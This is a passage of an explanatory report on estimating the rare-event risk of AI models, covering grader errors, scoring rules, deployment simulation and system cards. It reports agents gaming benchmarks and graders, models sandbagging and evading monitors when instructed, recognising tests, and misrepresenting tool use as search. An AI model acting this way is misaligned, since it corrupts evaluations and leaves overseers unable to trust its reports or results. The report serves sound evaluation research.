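An agent can also pass a working test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 agent runs that had passed their tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 exploited the test in at least one passing run on 73% of the 49 tasks compared. A common shortcut was to read the reference solution in the project's git history, the record of changes to its code.

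The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The zero comes from 96 tasks, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had used an exploit on 12 of those 13. So a high pass rate may not measure how often an agent can do the work itself.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents exploited planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a system that searches popular agent benchmarks for shortcuts. It was tested on ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on most of the ten without solving a single task.

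### Why better sampling can make it worse

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the chance that the grader accepts a result, whether or not it is correct. They can also find grader mistakes too rare to show up in direct sampling. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 10⁻⁹ (29.9 bits) and gives an empty answer, which the grader accepts, with probability 10⁻⁷ (23.3 bits). With 10,000 direct draws, the evaluator almost certainly sees no acceptances and can correctly report a depth of at least 11.7 bits. A proposal trained on accepted answers would learn to produce empty ones, because they are a hundred times as common as solutions. The evaluator would then report 23.3 bits instead of 29.9, with a small error bar. Splitting has the same problem if the grader's score is the progress measure, since it copies the runs that score highest.

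Models trained against a flawed grader learn such tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer with just the phrase "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

The remedy for grader errors is to recheck accepted results with a more reliable grader, often a person, and keep the importance weights when recomputing the estimate. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 draws pass, of which 3,600 are genuine and have a weight of 10⁻⁶ each, while 400 are mistakes and have a weight of 10⁻⁴ each. The uncorrected estimate is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 17.8 bits. The mistakes carry 92% of the weight, so removing them lowers the estimate to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, or 21.4 bits. Multiplying the uncorrected estimate by 0.9, because 90% of the accepted draws are genuine, would barely change it.

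The evaluator can recheck a sample of the 4,000 accepted draws. If the evaluator picks draws with probability proportional to their weight, about 8% of the sample will be genuine, and multiplying the estimate by that share corrects it. If none of the sample is genuine, the proposal has probably learned only the grader's mistakes, and the evaluator should train a new proposal with a better grader.

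With direct sampling, all weights are equal, so the unweighted share of accepted results that are genuine can be used. In the opening example, ten million draws give about 1,000 accepted results, of which about ten are genuine. Rechecking all 1,000 gives the depth to within about half a bit. Measuring e separately and subtracting it would require grading about a billion known failures for the same accuracy.

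Rechecking with a second grader can't recover successes that the first rejected, and the second grader's own false acceptances also limit the measurable depth. Two graders that each wrongly accept one failure in 10,000 would together accept one in 100 million if their errors were independent, but they seldom are. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading models, used as graders, were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found more varied errors among three leading models, with an average overlap of 16% to 21%. But if the second grader also accepts even a fifth of the first grader's false acceptances, adding it extends the measurable depth by only 2.3 bits.

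### Checking the estimator

Even with a perfect grader, the sampling method can be wrong. The most direct check is to compare its estimates with brute-force results for events just common enough to count, as Wu and Hilton did. They developed their methods on four types of input and tested the finished versions on four others, which guards against tuning the methods to the test inputs.

Brute force can't detect errors that appear only at greater depths than it can reach. Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS, their splitting method, with Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) on the four-layer model. They used a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. For targets less than about 21 bits deep, QLD had the lower loss, 9.9 against 30.7. For targets between about 28 and 30 bits deep, GA-AMLS had the lower loss, 18.6 against 95.3. Someone who could test only the shallower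 targets would have picked the wrong method for the deeper ones.

A method for estimating depth can be tested on events of known probability, which can be made as deep as needed. For example, if an event has a measured depth of 10 bits, requiring 20 fair coin flips to land heads as well raises the depth to 30 bits. Comparing the method's estimate with this figure catches mistakes in the weights or the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the method can find a rare behaviour in a model, because coin flips are easy to steer toward heads.

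Independent repeats of an estimate show its random error but not any bias the repeats share. For example, GA-AMLS's repeats agreed closely even on targets where its estimates were far off.

Comparing different methods is a better check, but importance sampling and splitting will still produce the same wrong estimate if they share a grader that accepts empty answers. When two methods give different estimates, the higher probability is the safer choice only if both methods are unbiased. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is biased and tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

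The evaluator can also run the method at a *ladder* of thresholds, from scores that direct sampling can check up to the achievement itself. The estimates should match direct sampling at the lower thresholds, and the estimated probability should never rise as the threshold rises. A ladder can also reveal the grader's floor. If the grader makes one false acceptance in 10,000 at every threshold, events with true depths of 8, 12, 16 and 20 bits appear to have depths of 8.0, 11.5, 13.1 and 13.3. The ladder misses a change above the highest threshold that direct sampling can check, such as a shortcut that only one run in a million finds.

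The first check is to look for impossible results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a first grading run that marked every trivia answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model correct, because the program that read the verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT".

### Scoring an estimate

When researchers know the true probabilities, they rank methods with a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change which method ranks first. Suppose the true probability q is 10⁻⁶, and one estimate is ten times too high while another is ten times too low. The table gives the penalty for each, and for an estimate of zero. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

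| Scoring rule | Estimate of 10⁻⁷ | Estimate of 10⁻⁵ | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| Squared log error, in bits | 11.0 | 11.0 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1,065 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Squared error hardly distinguishes an estimate of 10⁻⁷ from an estimate of zero, although the first is off by 3.3 bits and the second by infinitely many. Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which is q/p̂ − ln(q/p̂) − 1 for a true probability q and an estimate p̂. This loss depends only on the ratio q/p̂, and it penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor.

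Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which integrates a penalty from the true probability q to the estimate. At each probability t in between, the penalty is the distance from q multiplied by (t + ε)^(−α). The small shift ε (3.5 × 10⁻¹² in the table) keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. They then multiply the result by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss at any depth in the tail. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction are penalized equally, and at α = 3, a tenfold underestimate is penalized a hundred times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Without the shift, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest an α between 3 and 6.

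They also want the rule to be *proper*, which means that reporting one's honest probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an evaluator thinks 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ are equally likely to be the event's true probability. The evaluator's overall probability for the event is then their average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁶. Reporting that average minimizes expected Itakura–Saito loss, while reporting 10⁻⁶, the probability at the average depth, minimizes expected squared log error. The new loss is proper until it is multiplied by q^(α − 2), which depends on the unknown true probability. At α = 1.5, that factor makes 10⁻⁶ the best report here too. That report suits someone who wants the right depth on average, but it understates the expected number of harmful events about fivefold.

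#### The better method depends on the cost of errors

The next table gives the average losses that Parulekar and Liu found for the two methods on Wu and Hilton's targets. Lower is better.

| Model | Equal costs (α = 1.5): Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Equal costs: GA-AMLS | Underestimates cost more (α = 2): Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Underestimates cost more: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
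| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Both halves of the table use the same estimates. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes gives a probability that is far too low, and at α = 2 those few cases dominate its score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, which protects it from this penalty. Someone screening a model for a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer it, while someone rating how impressive a result is has less reason to. GA-AMLS's lead when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally is also less secure than the table suggests, because it no longer won on every model when Parulekar and Liu left out the rarest targets, whose true probabilities are the least certain.

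They also criticise the curve that Wu and Hilton fitted to known probabilities to correct each method's estimates before scoring them, because an evaluator facing an unmeasurable event has no known probabilities at the same depth. The curve replaces an estimate x with axᶜ + b. Every zero therefore becomes b, and a method that always returned zero would score as well as the best constant guess. Importance sampling came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, which used the corrected estimates. Parulekar and Liu compared the raw estimates at equal compute, and both importance samplers came last on average for every model, largely because they often returned zero.

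Known probabilities are still useful for tuning an estimator if they come from events common enough for an evaluator to measure directly. Parulekar and Liu chose the main settings of GA-AMLS using targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure, before running it on rarer ones.

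## From a tail estimate to a dangerous-capability judgement

An AI that completes a dangerous task once in a million attempts may be harmless or a serious threat, depending on what an attempt costs, what happens after a failure and how many people use the system.

### What retries cost

A 20-bit task takes about 1.05 million attempts on average. That costs about $105,000 at $0.10 an attempt, or about $10.5 million at $10 an attempt. Budgeting for a 95% chance of success triples either figure. If an attempt takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would need about 44 days on average.

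These figures hold only if the attacker can tell which attempts succeed. Someone trying to break into a program can run every attempt against their own copy and see at once whether it worked. But if each candidate needs a $10,000 laboratory test, the tests alone cost $10.5 billion.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose a defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that a success comes before the first detection is p/(p + d(1 − p)), or roughly p/d when p is much smaller than d. With a 20-bit task and a 1% chance of detection, the attacker succeeds about once in 10,500 campaigns, a depth of 13.4 bits. If the defender notices every failure, the attacker gets only one try and the depth is 20 bits.

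An attacker who can save partial progress needs far fewer tries. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent passes each with probability 1/32, so an uninterrupted run has a depth of 20 bits. If the agent must start over after every failure, finishing takes about 1.08 million tries at individual steps on average. If it keeps the steps it has passed, it needs an average of 32 tries per step, or 128 in total. At $0.10 a try, the cost falls from $108,000 to less than $13.

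When an agent has failed every test, its estimated chance of success depends heavily on whether a failure erases its progress, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper reanalyses a four-milestone task from Google DeepMind's 2024 study, on which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. It calculates how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If a failure erases all progress, the limit rises to 169 by the paper's formula, or 185 by a more exact computer search.

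The same 40 failures support both answers. If the four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate per milestone compatible with the failures is 8.8%. An agent that must restart after each failure needs four successes in a row. The probability of this is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ from any given starting point, and 169 tries contain 166 possible starting points. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and the probability of getting them is 0.8% within ten tries and just over 1% within eleven.

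Both answers assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above the rate in the test, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if one hidden factor decides every attempt, such as whether the model knows the right technique. An agent that passes each of two milestones with probability r would then pass both with probability r, not r². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that testing from prepared starting points doesn't check this assumption.

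### Risk over many uses

After release, the number of uses takes the place of the number of retries. If a harmful event has probability p in each use, the chance of at least one event in n independent uses has the same formula as pass@k on a single problem:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

| Chance per use | Depth | At least one event in a million uses | At least one event in a billion uses | Average number in a billion uses |
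|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.3 bits | Almost certain | Almost certain | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.9 bits | 63% | Almost certain | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 29.9 bits | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 36.5 bits | 0.001% | 1% | 0.01 |

A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of even one event in a billion uses needs a depth of 36.5 bits. Showing this by counting events would take about 300 billion runs with no event.

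The formula requires queries to be independent, but not equally risky. If users' queries are independent draws from the same distribution, p is the average probability over that distribution. But suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that causes the event in one use in 1,000, and the event never happens without the flaw. The average probability is still one in a million, and a million uses still produce one event on average. The chance of any event is now only 0.1%, but if the flaw is there, users will see about 1,000 events.

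Retries on the same task show a similar pattern, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The 0.8% it left unsolved is about 39 times what independent attempts with an 88.0% chance of success would leave.

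Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that dependence also weakens test evidence. Suppose 2,000 runs without a failure consist of 20 tasks run 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing on a given task. The runs then amount to 20 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14% instead of 0.15%.

Zhao also argues that a failure rate depends on the user and the use as well as the model. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Someone who makes that kind of request in half of their uses sees a failure once in 2,000 uses, while someone who makes it once in 10,000 uses sees a failure once in ten million uses. The same model's failure rate differs by 12.3 bits between these two users.

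Attackers look for the requests a model is most likely to mishandle, and they learn from each refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, up from 18. That is not many for a determined attacker. For attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, for different values of n. This is more useful than an average rate because readers don't have to assume that the attempts are independent.

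### Ability beyond today's prompts

A success rate applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits used in the test. *Elicitation* means improving these, or fine-tuning the model, to find out what it can do at its best. On long tasks, moderate improvements can greatly change the depth. Suppose an agent must get 40 steps right in a row and has a 50% chance at each. The depth is 40 bits, and at $10 an attempt, completing the task once costs about $11 trillion on average. If a better tool raises the success rate per step to 80%, the depth falls to 12.9 bits and the average cost to about $75,000.

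In two 2026 experiments described earlier, the measured result rose more than fivefold, in one when researchers chose the worst paraphrase of a harmful request and in the other when they gave an agent a single hint. Neither experiment shows how much a skilled attacker could gain on a truly dangerous task.

Evaluators can't try every improvement before a release. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, recommends that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at how the agent still fails, and judge which of those failures would be easy to fix with more work. An agent that fails because its tool cuts off long outputs is much closer to success than one that never finds the right approach, even if both score zero in 100 runs.

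How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company promises to fine-tune the model, give it suitable tools and extrapolate to the resources of likely attackers. The assessment scored this commitment at 75% and raised the questions of what resources the company assumes attackers have and how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

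Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can miss a capability but never report one that isn't there. The estimated danger is the most severe level at which the system passed a test, so any error is an underestimate. If the tests have a constant sensitivity of two per level of severity, a system half a level beyond a danger threshold escapes detection with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in danger doesn't go unnoticed for long.

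#### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This shows that the model can sandbag, not that it does so unprompted. But the possibility of sandbagging limits what evaluators can conclude from repeated failures. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and would always hide it in tests. The evaluator's probability that the model has the ability can't fall below 1%, however many tests it fails, because a model that hides the ability would fail them all too.

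Refusals can also hide an ability, so developers test "helpful-only" versions trained to answer requests that the released model would refuse. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for the company's harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be so easy that it couldn't separate strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. A model trained not to refuse may still underperform for other reasons.

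A model must recognise tests to behave differently in them, and ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, the model labelled almost all of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts how often the replacements show each kind of unwanted behaviour, and these rates serve as forecasts. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real use, so the developer can check the forecasts. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share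 as for real ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour before looking at the real rates. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5, or 0.6 bits, across several releases, but add that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

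For GPT-5.4, the largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, so the forecast overstated the depth by 4.4 bits. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

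Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts are still valuable, since these changes are what a developer most needs to know about before release.

The method is a form of direct sampling and has the same limit. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or 17.6 bits. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

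Evaluators could estimate further into the tail by replaying the riskiest conversations more often and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. But the simulation covers only one answer at a time, and its conversations come from users of an older model. A new model might attract uses that are missing from those conversations, and reweighting can't add them.

Outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations. With the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, a difference of only about half a bit.

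### What system cards report

Developers publish test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The one for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests with known attacks. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also warns that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use.

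A test that is good at finding failures is often poor at measuring how common they are. Zhao cites older software research that found that about a third of the known faults in nine IBM products each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Likewise, the number of successful attacks that testers find is weak evidence of how often users will encounter one.

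In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but it doesn't reach far into the tail. Even if 54,000 independent tasks produced no flags, the rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, a depth of 14.1 bits.

Final judgements are usually stated in words. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". A review of the system card for two later models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that the rating had moved to "low". Readers can see that the rated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold. Anthropic also mentions "rare cases" of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1 in internal use. To estimate how many such cases to expect in a million uses, a reader needs the number of cases and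 the number of runs that the company monitored.

Describing risk in words has the advantage that the description can include severity. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic described Mythos as its best-aligned model by every measure Anthropic reports, but also as the one with the greatest alignment risk. The explanation was that its failures were rare but very capable and reckless. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high, even though tail depth alone would show an improvement of one bit.

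Many release rules depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, and random error can affect that result too. *HiBayES* (2025), which proposes a statistical method for AI evaluations, points out that a single overall score doesn't show whether a model has really passed. A score of 82% on 500 independent questions has a 95% interval from about 78% to 85%, so the model's true accuracy could be below an 80% standard.

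### Using tail estimates in release decisions

The main argument for using tail estimates is that developers make assumptions about the tail whether or not they estimate it. A developer who tests a model 10,000 times and then releases it for a billion uses is assuming something about events rarer than one in 10,000. An explicit estimate, such as Jones and colleagues' forecasts of a model's worst queries, at least lets others examine that assumption.

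The estimates don't have to be precise to be useful. If a developer needs a depth of 36.5 bits and the estimate is 20, an error of three or four bits wouldn't change the decision. Developers can also compare models without knowing the true rate in use. Eshra and colleagues propose choosing between candidate models by their tail risk on the same set of prompts, and using the results to decide which kinds of input need more safety training.

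Of the methods they examined, Højmark and colleagues trusted only counting complete runs to put a reliable upper limit on success at realistic tasks, and they advised against using the others for critical decisions yet. Estimates based on milestones or expert help are usually too low, which is the more serious error when the ability is dangerous. The researchers suggested that future work draw more on the established mathematics of rare-event sampling.

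Researchers have since done this with the importance sampling and splitting methods described earlier. Those methods avoid some of the problems with milestones, but the checks on them at around 30 bits involve single words in short texts, not an agent breaking into a network. The objection therefore still applies to an estimate that a dangerous success is too rare to worry about.

An estimate that a success is likelier than expected needs less caution than an estimate that it is rarer. An unbiased method rarely gives a probability that is far too high, and it produces examples that people can read to rule out grader errors. Suppose a developer has seen no successes in 10,000 runs, and importance sampling then gives a probability of 10⁻⁶, with genuine successes accounting for most of the estimate. A million uses would probably produce at least one success, which is a good reason to delay the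 release or add safeguards. If the estimate had been 10⁻¹², the developer would still have to check whether the method had missed an easier route. The 10,000 failures alone would show only that the probability is below about one in 3,300.
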